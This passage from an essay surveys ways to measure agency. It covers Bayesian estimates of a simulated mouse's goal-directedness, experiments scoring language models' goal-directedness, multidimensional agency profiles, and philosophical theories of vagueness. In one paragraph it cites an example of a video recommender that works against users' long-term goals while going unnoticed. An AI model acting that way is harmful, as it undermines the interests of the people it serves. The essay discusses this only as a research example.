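The 80% mouse has w = 0.6 and the 60% mouse has w = 0.2. The observer now spreads the prior over every value of w from 0 to 1 and updates on the moves. If k of n moves go to the cheese, the likelihood of each w is ((1 + w) ÷ 2)^k × ((1 − w) ÷ 2)^(n − k). The posterior is a curve over the possible amounts, and more evidence makes it narrower:

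| Moves watched | w for the 80% mouse | w for the 60% mouse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6 ± 0.16 | 0.2 ± 0.19 |
| 10,000 | 0.6 ± 0.016 | 0.2 ± 0.019 |

(The margins contain about 95% of the posterior. They are for typical records, and the 60% mouse's curve after 100 moves is cut off at zero.)

Kamary, Mengersen and colleagues (2014), in *Bayesian hypothesis testing as a mixture estimation model*, propose this as a general replacement for the posterior probability of a hypothesis. They treat each observation as coming from one hypothesis with probability α and from the other with probability 1 − α, and report the posterior over α. If one hypothesis is exactly right, the posterior over α concentrates at that hypothesis's end of the scale, so the method can still clearly identify it. They warn that an estimate of α isn't a substitute for the numerical value of the posterior probability. *50 shades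 of Bayesian testing of hypotheses* (2022) restates the proposal and supports it partly because it is closer to measuring than to making a yes-or-no decision.

The method resolves the fair-coin paradox. An equal mixture of the 40% and 60% hypotheses lands heads half the time, so α settles at 0.5. The observer therefore becomes nearly certain that the coin lies exactly between the two hypotheses, rather than nearly certain of a false one. The margin of error on α is about 0.16 after 1,000 tosses and 0.005 after a million.

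A posterior over the amount can also be used to calculate probabilities. After 100 moves, the probability that w is above 0.5 is about 0.9 for the 80% mouse and about 0.0004 for the 60% mouse. These probabilities distinguish the two mice, while the credence that each is "an agent and not random" will eventually be close to 1 for both. The posterior could also be used to calculate expected harm if the harm depended on how strongly a system pursues its goal.

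An observer who thinks the mouse might have no interest in cheese at all needs a prior that gives w = 0 some probability of its own, because a smooth curve gives any exact value a probability of zero. The observer can then report both a credence that w is above zero and an estimate of how large w is.

The estimate still depends on a model that may be wrong. A mouse that always finds the cheese when it is on the left but moves at random when it is on the right gets w = 0.5, with a margin that shrinks as observations accumulate. The observer can't tell from the posterior that 0.5 describes the mouse's behaviour on neither side, so they should also check each side separately. The margin can be wrong too. Jewson explains that a Bayesian interval from a misspecified model doesn't have the error rate it appears to have. For example, if the mouse repeats each decision for ten moves, 10,000 moves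 contain only 1,000 independent decisions. The correct margin is then about 0.05, three times the one in the table.

### Partial members and uncertain members

Statisticians use different kinds of models for an individual who belongs to one unknown group and an individual who belongs partly to several. Erosheva and Fienberg (2011) distinguish, in *Mixed Membership Models*, a person whose ancestry is one quarter European and three quarters Asian from a person who has a 25% chance of being European and a 75% chance of being Asian. Heller, Williamson and Ghahramani (2008) note in *Statistical Models for Partial Membership* that a DNA test could remove uncertainty about a person's ancestry but couldn't change it.

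A latent-class model assumes that each individual belongs wholly to one class and calculates the probability that it belongs to each. A mixed-membership model gives each individual a share in every class, and different things the individual does can come from different classes. Erosheva, Fienberg and Joutard (2007), in *Describing disability through individual-level mixture models for multivariate binary data*, used a mixed-membership model to study older Americans' difficulties with 16 everyday activities, such as bathing, cooking and managing money. A person can be close to a healthy profile on some of these activities and a disabled one on others, so a single class would describe that person badly.

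The same distinction applies to mice. Suppose 1,000 mice make ten choices each, and 80% of all the choices are right. It might be that 600 mice always seek the cheese and 400 always move at random, or that every mouse has w = 0.6.

| Result | 600 seekers and 400 random movers | 1,000 mice with w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mice with all ten choices right | about 600 | about 107 |
| Mice with exactly eight right | about 18 | about 302 |

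If each mouse made only one choice, both populations would make about 800 right choices and nobody could tell them apart, but it is easy to do so when each mouse makes ten choices.

An observer who uses the wrong model can become almost certain that identical mice belong to two different groups. Suppose that every mouse has w = 0.6, but the observer uses the latent-class model with its 600 seekers and 400 random movers. About 107 mice happen to get all ten right, and the observer gives each of them a probability above 0.999 of being a seeker. The observer gives the other 893 or so a probability of 0, because a perfect seeker never misses.

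But a good fit doesn't prove that membership is partial. Erosheva and colleagues prove that a latent-class model with enough classes can reproduce any mixed-membership model exactly. With two groups and ten choices, it needs up to 2¹⁰ (1,024) classes, one for each way of labelling the ten choices as "seeking" or "random", and the classes' probabilities have to follow a particular pattern. The mixed-membership model is simpler, which is a good reason to prefer it, but an observer who insists on all-or-nothing classes can always match its predictions.

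Partial membership can also take more than one form. In a mixed-membership model, the mouse switches between seeking and moving at random. Heller and colleagues instead blend the groups into a single intermediate pattern of behaviour. *Partial membership models for soft clustering of multivariate football player performance data* (Seri, Rocci and Murphy, 2024) applies this approach to players in Italy's top football league. In this model, a player split equally between striker and midfielder has a style that combines the two, and the equal split doesn't express uncertainty about the player's role.

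For a single choice, blending a goal-seeking policy with uniform chance as Heller and colleagues do is the same as reducing β, the rationality parameter in MEG. A half share in the goal-seeking policy halves β. This share can differ a lot from the share obtained by switching between the policy and chance. Suppose a mouse that goes to the cheese 99% of the time counts as the full member. A mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time then has a share of 0.61 if it switches between the full member's policy and chance, but only 0.30 if it blends them. Both figures describe the same behaviour, so a posterior over the amount means little until the observer says which scale it is on.

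Heller and colleagues' model also has a parameter for how mixed the individuals in a population are. At one extreme, each individual belongs wholly to one group, and at the other, all individuals have the same mixture. The data can help determine where a population lies between these extremes, so an observer who sees many mice each make many choices needn't assume in advance that "cheese-seeker" is an all-or-nothing category.

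## What agency scores for language models measure

Measures like MEG are hard to compute for a language model because it can pursue almost any goal that a user types in, and nobody can list all the policies it might follow. The simulated mouse, by contrast, has one known goal and two options. Researchers have proposed several scores that are easier to compute for language models. Some are credences, some are amounts and some are verdicts, and their names don't always make clear which.

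### A classifier's probability

In 2024, Xu and Rivera tried to extend their goal-directedness score to language models. The score, G, equals p ÷ (1 − p), where p is a classifier's probability that a policy came from optimising for a goal. In small environments, they also compared dense goals, which give a reward or penalty in every state, with sparse goals, which do so in only a few. They reasoned that a policy for a sparse goal is more goal-directed because it has to look further ahead.

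For language models, the researchers replaced sparse goals with sparse training. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, on school mathematics problems. Dense training corrected every token (a word or part of a word) in an answer, while sparse training corrected only one or ten tokens chosen at random. A classifier then used the model's internal activations to estimate the probability that the training had been sparse. On models fine-tuned with a different set of problems, it was over 70% accurate for dense training. It also classed a model trained on pairs of better and worse answers as sparse, with about 66% accuracy.

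This probability is a credence about how the model was trained, but Xu and Rivera partly read it as an amount. A classifier trained only on examples of one-token and dense training gave the ten-token models intermediate ratings, which they count as the correct result. It may be, but a classifier also gives intermediate ratings to cases that are hard to classify.

Xu and Rivera's appendix mentions a problem that affects credences but not amounts. If policies drawn through goals are too easy to tell from random ones, the ratings will cluster near 0 and 1, so they suggest comparing more similar kinds of policy. Also, G equals 1 when p is 0.5, the starting value before the classifier has any information about the policy. A G of 1 could therefore mean a moderate amount of goal-directedness or a lack of information.

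The appendix also compares the method with that of Orseau and colleagues. Drawing a policy at random replaces their mixture of devices and drawing a goal replaces their mixture of agents, so p is the same kind of number as their posterior. Xu and Rivera call the random draw of a policy a rough approximation of a more elegant definition.

It is unclear how well the classifiers measure goal-directedness. In a simulated game where a taxi fetches and delivers a passenger, Xu and Rivera randomly changed 70 to 80 actions in each trained policy, so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The classifiers rated the damaged policies about as goal-directed as the originals. Xu and Rivera consider this evidence against their method, although they question the definition of coherence used in the test.

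It is also unclear whether sparse training makes a language model more goal-directed. If the random token changes at every training step, the one-token loss equals the dense loss on average. Both kinds of training then push the model towards the same answers, and the classifier may only be detecting that sparse training is noisier.

### How far models use their abilities

Everitt and colleagues propose dividing a model's improvement over random choices by the improvement that its abilities would allow. To estimate those abilities, they split each task into parts and test the model on each part separately. All the tasks involve three to five simulated blocks.

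| Task | What the model has to do | What the researchers test separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest possible tower from two of them | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers that are as equal as possible | Listing arrangements, working out their heights, picking the best |
| Plan and execute | Build the two towers step by step | The same skills, plus building an arrangement on request |
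| Combined | Build the two towers from blocks of unknown height | All of these skills |

Each measurement of a block's height has a random error of about 10%, and the model can take any number of measurements. In the last two tasks, each action has a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, and each update has a 20% chance of including an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.

For information gathering, a simulation estimates how well the model could do. It takes the blocks' true heights, adds errors like those the model made when its only task was to estimate heights, and stacks the two blocks that then look tallest. The average tower height over 10,000 repetitions is the best performance to expect from a model with that measuring ability.

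For example, with four blocks, two random ones make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the two tallest make one of 17 cm. Suppose one model measures well enough to average 16.8 cm but stops measuring too soon and averages 16.35 cm. Its score is (16.35 − 15) ÷ (16.8 − 15) = 0.75. A second model measures so badly that it can average at most 16.2 cm, and it does. It scores 1, although its towers are shorter on average than the first model's.

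This score is an amount, because more runs only narrow its margin of error. A score below 0 means the model does worse than chance, and a score above 1 means the researchers underestimated its abilities.

In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, running each task and subtask 30 times. Most fell short of a full score, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash coming closest. These two seemed to fall slightly short on information gathering and the combined task, but the margins of error were too wide to be sure.

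The most common failing was taking too few measurements. Every model measured blocks less often when estimating height was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run of the combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each. Three readings were above 10 cm, which is taller than any block in the experiment. The model wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but it continued without taking any more.

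The scores compare how well a model does a task with how well its separate skills would allow it to do. No model was perfect at both planning and building an arrangement, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high because they did about as well as their skills allowed. OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored lower because they were almost perfect at building an arrangement on request but no better than the other models when they also had to plan it.

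One alternative explanation is that models get worse as a conversation gets longer. To check this, the researchers had the Gemini models do the subtasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the full task, so length doesn't explain the whole shortfall.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Apart from the Gemini models, their order was also similar in a test of whether a model would rebuild a tower after it fell down. This makes it more plausible that the score reflects something stable about a model. But the score depends on the prompt as well as the model. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better at information gathering when the prompt told it to "really go for it", and worse when told that its answer didn't matter.

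The estimate of ability is the weakest part of the method. If the hasty model also stopped measuring too soon in the separate test, the researchers would mistake its lack of effort for a lack of ability. They would predict a tower of 16.35 cm, and the model's score would rise from 0.75 to 1 even though it built the same towers. A model that made equally little effort on every task would score 1. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they assume small tasks need less goal-directedness than large ones. The drop in measurements supports this assumption, but the models may still have made less than full effort on the small tasks, in which case their true scores are lower.

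The score also covers only the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short, and a model that skips measurements could be pursuing that goal very effectively.

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on newer models, which might score differently. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* is the closest later work. It tests GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, in grid mazes and reports several measurements instead of a single score. When the model needed a key to open a door on the way to its goal, it succeeded every time. When the maze had no door, so the key was useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key.

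The researchers also trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to recover where the model located itself and the goal. The maps were coarse, but the model's moves broadly fitted them. This approach could help separate effort from ability, because a model that heads for the wrong square after misplacing the goal on its internal map is still trying to reach it.

### Several dimensions

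Some researchers describe a system's agency with a profile that rates it separately on several dimensions. MacDermott and colleagues list eight dimensions in their forum post. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* uses five, and Crook's *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems* uses a different set of eight. Boddy and Joseph's *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes three.

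| Account | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| MacDermott and colleagues | Range of options, influence, speed of adaptation, effectiveness of adaptation, robustness, ability to switch to new goals, coherence, self-preservation |
| Dung | Goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy (affecting the world without help), planning, intentionality (acting for reasons) |
| Crook | Autonomy, goal-directedness, reflexivity (reflecting on one's goals), structural coherence, embodiment, flexibility, learning, temporal coherence |
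| Boddy and Joseph | Preference rigidity, independent operation, goal persistence |

Few of these dimensions have an agreed scale. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measures for some of theirs, such as measuring coherence by the similarity of the goals behind a system's different decisions. Dung describes low and high levels in words, and Crook plots profiles on a chart but calls the values rough estimates.

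Boddy and Joseph propose scoring each dimension from −1 to 1. Preference rigidity is how consistent an agent's preferences are across tasks, independent operation is how far it can proceed without asking a human, and goal persistence is how far it keeps pursuing a goal after setbacks. To measure persistence, for example, researchers would train a probe on activations from scenarios that involve it. They could then raise or lower the agent's persistence by adding a suitable vector to its activations.

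A probe of this kind outputs log odds, which express a credence about what sort of scenario the activations came from. Boddy and Joseph turn the log odds into an amount by choosing a unit such that moving the slider by one unit shifts the log odds by one standard deviation across a set of calibration examples, so the size of a unit depends on which examples the researchers pick. They report no experiments, so it is still unknown whether such probes would detect persistence or just the kind of wording that tends to go with it.

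Even with perfect measurements, several dimensions may not give a single ranking. Boddy and Joseph suggest that an agent running critical infrastructure might need low independence but high persistence, and that a research assistant might benefit from more independence. Suppose that two agents built along these lines have the following scores:

| | Persistent agent | Independent agent |
|---|---|---|
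| Preference rigidity | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Independent operation | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Goal persistence | 0.4 | 0 |
| Average, equal weights | −0.13 | −0.07 |
| Average, persistence counted twice | 0 | −0.05 |

The independent agent has more agency if independence and persistence are weighted equally, but the persistent agent has more if persistence has over 1.5 times the weight of independence. Further testing of the agents could not show what the weights should be.

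Equal weights aren't a neutral choice either, because their effect depends on the units. If the researchers halve the unit of persistence, the persistent agent's persistence score rises from 0.4 to 0.8, and that agent ranks higher overall even with equal weights.

Dung's account uses no weights. Taken literally, it implies that one system has more agency than another if the first is at least equal on every dimension and higher on some. This rule leaves the two agents unranked. But a third agent scoring −0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 would have more agency than either of them under any positive weights.

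The rule can rank fewer pairs as the number of dimensions grows. If the dimensions were unrelated and there were no ties, it would rank one pair in 4 with three dimensions, one in 16 with five and one in 128 with eight. In practice many dimensions probably rise together, which would make more pairs comparable. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo and a human, which the rule cannot rank because AlphaGo is more coherent but has far fewer options.

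Crook gives a practical reason for keeping the whole profile. A system that recommends videos scores high on goal-directedness and fairly high on learning, but very low on embodiment and fairly low on autonomy. People mostly recognise agents by features such as having a body and moving by themselves, so they may not notice that the recommender is effectively working against their long-term goals. Averaging the scores would make the system look middling throughout and hide the combination that worries Crook.

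### How levels turn amounts into verdicts

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, sort systems into three classes by how they process information:

- **Class I** systems respond only to their current input.
- **Class II** systems also have a memory but follow a fixed rule.
- **Class III** systems change their rule as a result of their own activity.

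Kagan and colleagues argue that only Class III systems can be agents, though not all of them are. A system's class can therefore rule out agency but can't establish it. Suppose an observer who accepts this claim starts with a credence of 0.5 that a system is an agent, and thinks that 40% of non-agents are in Class III. Learning that the system is in Class I or II lowers the credence to 0, while learning that it is in Class III raises it only to 0.71.

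The boundary between Classes II and III seems to depend on how one describes the system. One can say that a system that learns changes its rule, or that it follows a fixed learning rule and stores what it has learned in memory. A language model that adapts within a conversation could therefore belong to either class. Kagan and colleagues reject the idea that agency depends on the observer's frame of reference because agency would then not be an objective feature of a system, but this objection may also apply to their own classes.

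*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveys a much larger collection of measures for five dimensions: environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and temporal coherence. Many are plain amounts, such as the share of an agent's actions that repeat earlier ones, but others have a pass mark. Meshkov, for example, divides the smallest number of actions a task needs by the number the agent took, and proposes 0.80 as the standard. For a task that needs eight actions, an agent passes with ten (0.80) and fails with eleven (0.73).

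Levels work like a series of pass marks. Lassiter and Bent describe a test by Chiappetta and Mahari that scores a system from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment and coherence. The levels for purpose are:

| Level | What the system does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Only reacts, with no goal |
| 1 | Can restate a goal but is easy to redirect |
| 2 | Keeps a goal within one context or for a short time |
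| 3 | Keeps a goal despite distractions or moderate disturbances |
| 4 | Pursues goals robustly across different contexts |

A level is a coarse amount of agency, and it becomes a verdict when somebody attaches a consequence to it. Chiappetta and Mahari intend their levels to serve as thresholds for managing risk. Suppose a company requires extra supervision from level 3 upwards. The description of level 3 doesn't say how often a system must resist distraction, so an evaluator sets the minimum at 80% and distracts three systems 100 times each. The last column assumes that the evaluator initially considered every true rate from 0 to 100% equally likely.

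| System | Returned to its goal | Level | Credence that its true rate is at least 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 79 times | 2 | 0.36 |
| Second | 81 times | 3 | 0.56 |
| Third | 99 times | 3 | above 0.9999 |

The company supervises the second system like the third, although it behaves almost the same as the first. Someone who sees only "level 3" can't tell that the second system barely qualified, or that the evaluator thinks it only slightly more likely than not to belong there. Publishing the rate and the number of trials next to the level would fix this with almost no extra work.

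The overall level also depends on how the company combines the levels for each dimension. A system that scores 1 on volition and 4 on the other four dimensions has an average of 3.4. It reaches level 3 overall if the company uses the average, but not if every dimension has to reach level 3.

Some autonomy levels describe a product more than the model inside it. Feng and colleagues define an agent's autonomy by the user's role, from operator at level 1 through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer at level 5. They argue that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capabilities. The same model could therefore be at level 1 in a product that waits for instructions and at level 5 in one that only lets users watch.

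The threshold for calling a system an "agent" can be set almost anywhere on such a scale. Morris and colleagues define five levels of autonomy (tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and agent) and reserve "agent" for fully autonomous AI. Lassiter and Bent point out that most of what people call AI agents would not qualify. Dung sets the threshold near the bottom, requiring only minimal goal-directedness, so a chess program counts as an agent. Someone who follows Morris and colleagues would deny that the program is an agent, even if they agreed with Dung about everything it does.

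## What the probability means when "agent" has no sharp boundary

A credence has to be about something true or false, such as "this player is over two metres tall". "This system is an agent" may not qualify, because some systems may be borderline cases, and because "agent" and "device" may be two descriptions of the same thing. If two people can agree about everything a chess program does and still disagree about whether it is an agent, it is unclear what it means to say that the program is 60% likely to be one.

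### Four ways to arrive at 60%

Someone who gives a 60% probability that a system is an agent may know too little about the system, find that two descriptions of it fit almost equally well, know that it is a borderline case, or be unsure what "agent" means.

| Source of the 60% | Example | What would remove it | Does it survive complete information about the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance of the system's behaviour or internals | The mouse has made one run, towards the cheese, which takes an undecided observer to 0.62 | More runs, or a look inside | No |
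| A near tie between two descriptions | A thermostat's goal and its rule predict the same behaviour, and the observer's prior favours the goal by 3 to 2 | A situation in which the predictions differ or, if there is none, a different prior | Yes, if the predictions never differ |
| A known borderline case | The observer knows that the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time, but hesitates over whether that is enough | A decision about where to draw the line | Yes |
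| Doubt about the definition | AlphaGo's frozen network is an agent for Orseau and colleagues but generally not for Kenton and colleagues, and the observer is 60% sure that the questioner follows Orseau | Asking the questioner | Yes |

People usually respond to a middling probability by testing the system more, but more testing is sure to help only when the observer doesn't know enough about the system.

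A single probability can also combine uncertainty about the definition with uncertainty about the system. Suppose a colleague asks whether a system is an agent, and the observer thinks the colleague is equally likely to mean either of two definitions. The system certainly meets the looser one and has a 20% chance of meeting the stricter one. The observer's credence is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. Asking the colleague which definition they meant would change it to 1 or 0.2, while testing whether the system meets the stricter definition would change it to 1 or 0.5.

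Asking works only if the colleague has a definition in mind. *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* gives the example of "heavier than" as people used it before Newton. It is unclear whether they meant greater mass or greater weight. Similarly, many people who talk about AI agents have probably never considered whether a frozen network counts as one. If so, no fact about what they meant settles whether it does, and the network is a borderline case of "agent" as they use the word.

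### When both descriptions are true

McGregor and colleagues stress that a mechanical description and a description in terms of goals and beliefs are two explanations of one system's behaviour, not competing hypotheses. A chess move is both the movement of a piece of wood and an attack on the queen, and we don't ask which description is more probable. If "agent" and "device" are related in the same way, a system can be both, and the two probabilities need not add up to 1, although they do in Orseau and colleagues' formula.

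The formula can still give a credence about something else that is true or false, such as how the behaviour arose. For instance, an observer can be unsure, in the ordinary sense, whether Xu and Rivera drew a policy directly or through a goal. The equivalent for a thermostat is less clear, since its designers had a goal and built a rule to achieve it.

The credence could also be about which description predicts better. But then the thermostat's 0.5 means the two descriptions are known to predict equally well, so there is nothing to be uncertain about.

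McGregor and colleagues leave open whether a true agent must do more than behave as if it had goals. If it must, we can also be uncertain whether a system meets that further requirement, but the fit between a goal and the system's behaviour may be only weak evidence that it does.

### A boundary that nobody can find

If the philosopher Timothy Williamson is right about vagueness, ordinary credences work even for borderline cases. *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness* (Wright 1995) describes this kind of view, on which a sharp line separates bald people from non-bald people, and some cases seem borderline only because we don't know where the line falls.

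Suppose an observer knows that the mouse succeeds 80% of the time, and believes that an agent needs some minimum success rate, equally likely to be anywhere from 50% to 100%. The observer's credence that the minimum is below 80% is then 30 ÷ 50, or 0.6. This credence obeys the usual laws of probability and is about something true or false. Unlike a credence about tomorrow's weather, it will not change however long the observer watches the mouse.

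It is hard to believe that the line exists, because it is hard to see what could put it at 73.2% and not 73.3%. The OUDCE Philosophical Society's *Members' Day 2010 Handout* (2010) objects that any exact cut-off would seem arbitrary, and that we can't imagine even a theoretical way to find it. A defender can reply that some unknown principle fixes the boundary of each word. This reply is harder to accept for "agent" than for "bald", because the researchers who use "agent" most carefully have given it incompatible definitions.

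### Torn between two answers

In *The Things We Mean* (2003), Stephen Schiffer argues that hesitating over a borderline case is a different state of mind from being unsure of a fact. In *Vagueness-related Partial Belief and the Constitution of Borderline Cases* (2006), Wright explains the argument with an example in which Tom Cruise loses his hair one strand at a time while getting steadily fatter.

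Suppose an onlooker who can't weigh a man or count his hairs has a credence of 0.6 that he weighs more than 220 pounds and 0.6 that he has fewer than 7,000 hairs. If the two claims are independent, the credence that both are true should be 0.36, so the onlooker should lean towards each claim but against their combination. Now suppose that the man is borderline fat and borderline bald. Someone who leans slightly towards "he is fat" and slightly towards "he is bald" can lean just as far towards "he is fat and bald" without seeming irrational.

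Schiffer concludes that there is a special kind of partial belief for borderline cases. The degree of belief in "A and B" is the lower of the degrees of belief in A and in B, and the degree of belief in "A or B" is the higher. This kind of belief doesn't express ignorance. If soldiers march past in order from tallest to shortest, it is natural to say that each is less likely than the last to be over five foot ten, but odd to say that each is less likely to be tall.

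The rule for "and" matters because definitions of agency often combine several conditions. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* adopts a definition in which a system with a boundary must also be the source of its own actions, have a goal and adapt its behaviour to that goal. If an observer gives each of these three conditions 0.6, "it is an agent" also gets 0.6 under Schiffer's rule. If the three are independent facts that the observer is unsure about, "it is an agent" gets 0.6³, or about 0.22.

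Schiffer also keeps the two kinds of belief separate. An observer has an ordinary and a special degree of belief in both a claim and its negation, and the four degrees add up to 1. If the observer is certain that a system is half an agent, the two special degrees are 0.5 and the ordinary ones are 0. If a coin toss determines whether the system is fully an agent or not one at all, the ordinary degrees are 0.5 and the special ones are 0.

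But Schiffer's rules give odd results when two borderline cases are related. Suppose that "the 80% mouse is an agent" gets 0.6 and "the 60% mouse is an agent" gets 0.2. "Both mice are agents" then gets 0.2, the lower of the two. "The 60% mouse is an agent and the 80% mouse isn't" gets the lower of 0.2 and 0.4, which is also 0.2. That second claim should surely get 0, because the 80% mouse is better at what makes a mouse an agent.

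In *The Things We (Sorta Kinda) Believe*, MacFarlane gives a counterexample of this form about two men's heights, and another in which the four degrees don't add up to 1. In the second, John is unsure how many hairs Frank has and how tall Mary is, and some of the possibilities are borderline. For "Frank is bald and Mary is tall", the rules give ordinary degrees of 0.06 for and 0.44 against, and special degrees of 0.26 for and 0.21 against, which total 0.97. MacFarlane still finds the distinction between the two kinds of belief compelling, but thinks Schiffer has yet to work out the rules.

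Wright has a more basic objection. Schiffer tries to explain borderline cases by a special kind of belief that people could have about them. But a neurological disorder might give someone this kind of belief about whether it will snow tomorrow, which is not a borderline case of anything. To exclude such cases, Schiffer requires the belief to come from the concept. Wright argues that the vagueness then lies in the concept, and the belief is only its effect. Whichever of them is right, feeling torn about whether a language model is an agent doesn't show that it is a borderline case.

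### Degrees of truth that behave like probabilities

Dorothy Edgington's theory gives the right answer for the two mice. Edgington (1997), in *Vagueness by degrees*, gives each statement a "verity", which is how close it is to being clearly true. Verities follow the laws of probability:

verity(A and B) = verity(A) × verity(B, if we count A as true)

If we count the 60% mouse as an agent, we have to count the 80% mouse as one too. "Both mice are agents" therefore gets 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, and "the 60% mouse is an agent and the 80% mouse isn't" gets 0.2 × 0 = 0.

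The 80% mouse's verity of 0.6 happens to equal the credence of the observer who believed in a hidden boundary, but that observer's 0.6 reflected uncertainty about which minimum rate is correct. For Edgington, the mouse can be 0.6 of the way to being clearly an agent even if there is no hidden fact to discover. Keefe (2016), in *Degrees of belief, expected and actual*, describes a related idea, that a degree is the share of acceptable precise meanings of a word that make the statement true. If every minimum from 50% to 100% is equally acceptable, the 80% mouse is an agent under 60% of them.

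Decock and Douven (2017) point out that Edgington doesn't explain what verities derive from or why they should be probabilities. They try to explain both with a theory that represents concepts spatially and derives verities from how our concepts relate to one another. To apply this theory to agency, someone would have to choose the dimensions of the space, and Dung and Crook already disagree about which dimensions agency has.

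Treating verities as probabilities also has uncomfortable consequences. The verity of "He is fat and bald" goes back to 0.36 if being fat and being bald are independent, so anyone who shares Schiffer's intuition about Tom Cruise has to give it up. Or suppose there are 51 mice with success rates of 50%, 51% and so on up to 100%. Each acceptable minimum separates one pair of neighbours, so "there is a pair of neighbours of which only one is an agent" has a verity of 1, even though the verity for any particular pair is only 0.02. This resembles a lottery, in which some ticket is certain to win although each one will probably lose, except that no pair of mice is supposed to be special in the way the winning ticket is.

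Edgington suggests that verities and ordinary truth-values are two descriptions of one phenomenon and don't compete. *Verities and truth-values* rejects this, arguing that ordinary truth-values conflict with plausible principles relating them to verities. If that is right, an evaluator can't say that a system is an agent to degree 0.6 and also treat "it is an agent" as simply true or false.

### Expected truth

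Many real systems are both borderline cases of agency and poorly understood. Nicholas Smith's *Vagueness and Degrees of Truth* (2008) offers a single account of belief that covers both vagueness and uncertainty. Williams's review of the book, *Nicholas JJ Smith* (2011), explains the idea behind it. If two things are very similar in the respects that matter for a vague word, then statements applying the word to them must be very similar in truth. "This is a mouse" can't be false of an 80% mouse and true of an 81% mouse, so truth has to come in degrees.

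Smith's rule is that a degree of belief is an expected degree of truth. The observer lists the ways things might be, multiplies the probability of each by how true the statement would be in that case, and adds up the results:

degree of belief = P(case 1) × truth in case 1 + P(case 2) × truth in case 2 + …

Very different situations can produce the same answer:

| What the observer knows about the system | Calculation | Degree of belief that it is an agent | After complete information |
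|---|---|---|---|
| It is certainly half an agent | 1 × 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| It is equally likely to be a full agent or not one at all | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 | 0.5 | 1 or 0 |
| It is an agent to degree 0.4 (80% likely) or 0.9 (20% likely) | 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 or 0.9 |

The 0.5 doesn't show whether an investigation would be worth paying for, because it could mean that the system is certainly half an agent, in which case there is nothing left to find out.

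The observer also cannot work out from a value of 0.5 for each of two systems how likely it is that both are agents. If both are certainly half-agents, "both are agents" gets 0.5, because Smith, like Schiffer, gives a conjunction the lower of its parts' degrees. If each is equally likely to be a full agent or a non-agent, it gets 0.25 when the systems are independent and 0.5 when they are copies of each other.

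Betting shows the difference most clearly. An ordinary £100 bet that the system is an agent is worth £50 to someone who thinks a full agent and a non-agent equally likely, since an inspection will settle it. But Keefe notes that Smith advises against betting at all on a borderline statement, because the bet would never be decided. Keefe concludes that the combined number is of little use here without its components. Smith also considers a different kind of bet, which pays in proportion to how true the statement is. The certain half-agent would then pay exactly £50, while the other system would pay either £100 or nothing. The average is the same, but a cautious person would prefer the £50. (Keefe doubts that anybody could settle such a bet in practice.)

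*Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Rational Decision* (2025) argues that the two kinds of belief shouldn't be merged. Two rational people can have the same preferences and the same combined degree of belief, yet make different decisions. Smith's model contains the information needed to tell them apart, in the separate probabilities and degrees of truth, but reporting only the combined degree leaves that information out.

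Smith wants a total because people have to act. Someone who meets a possibly dangerous dog can't both back away slowly and run off screaming, so Smith argues that their tendency to treat the dog as dangerous must have one overall strength. Keefe replies that one action needn't come from one strength of belief. Keefe adapts a case of Edgington's, imagining someone who wants coffee and is offered a drink halfway between coffee and tea. This person may have no tendency to reach for it, and a drink slightly closer to coffee may be no more tempting.

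Keefe's main objection to Smith's rule is that it leaves no room for error about borderline cases. Two people can know a man's exact height and still disagree about the degree to which he is tall. The rule assigns them the same degree of belief anyway, because it uses the true degree rather than their judgements of it. Similarly, two evaluators who have measured the same mouse and rate it 0.5 and 0.7 as an agent would both have to believe "it is an agent" to the degree that it is true. Replacing the true degree with each evaluator's own estimate would let them disagree, but the result would then be the expected value only of their own ratings.

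### Fixing the frame

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* offers another reason to doubt that "this system is an agent" is true or false as it stands. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so. Whether that is a real goal depends on the observer's standard. The observer's reference frame consists of that standard and the choices of boundary, causal variables and what counts as adaptation.

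Once an observer fixes a frame, the claim that a system is an agent can again be true or false. If the frame requires a goal-directed system to respond to the temperature of the room, the claim is false of the broken thermostat, which always does the same thing. An observer who doesn't know that it is broken can have an ordinary credence in the claim and can test it by opening a window. Two observers may report 0.9 and 0.1 without contradicting each other if their frames differ, but they would disagree in the usual way if they had the same frame and the same evidence.

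This works only if the frame is precise. The four choices include what counts as "meaningful" pursuit of a goal and which changes count as "meaningful" adaptation, and *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* leaves the exact mathematics for later. A frame that requires "substantial" adaptation rules out some definitions but still leaves borderline cases.

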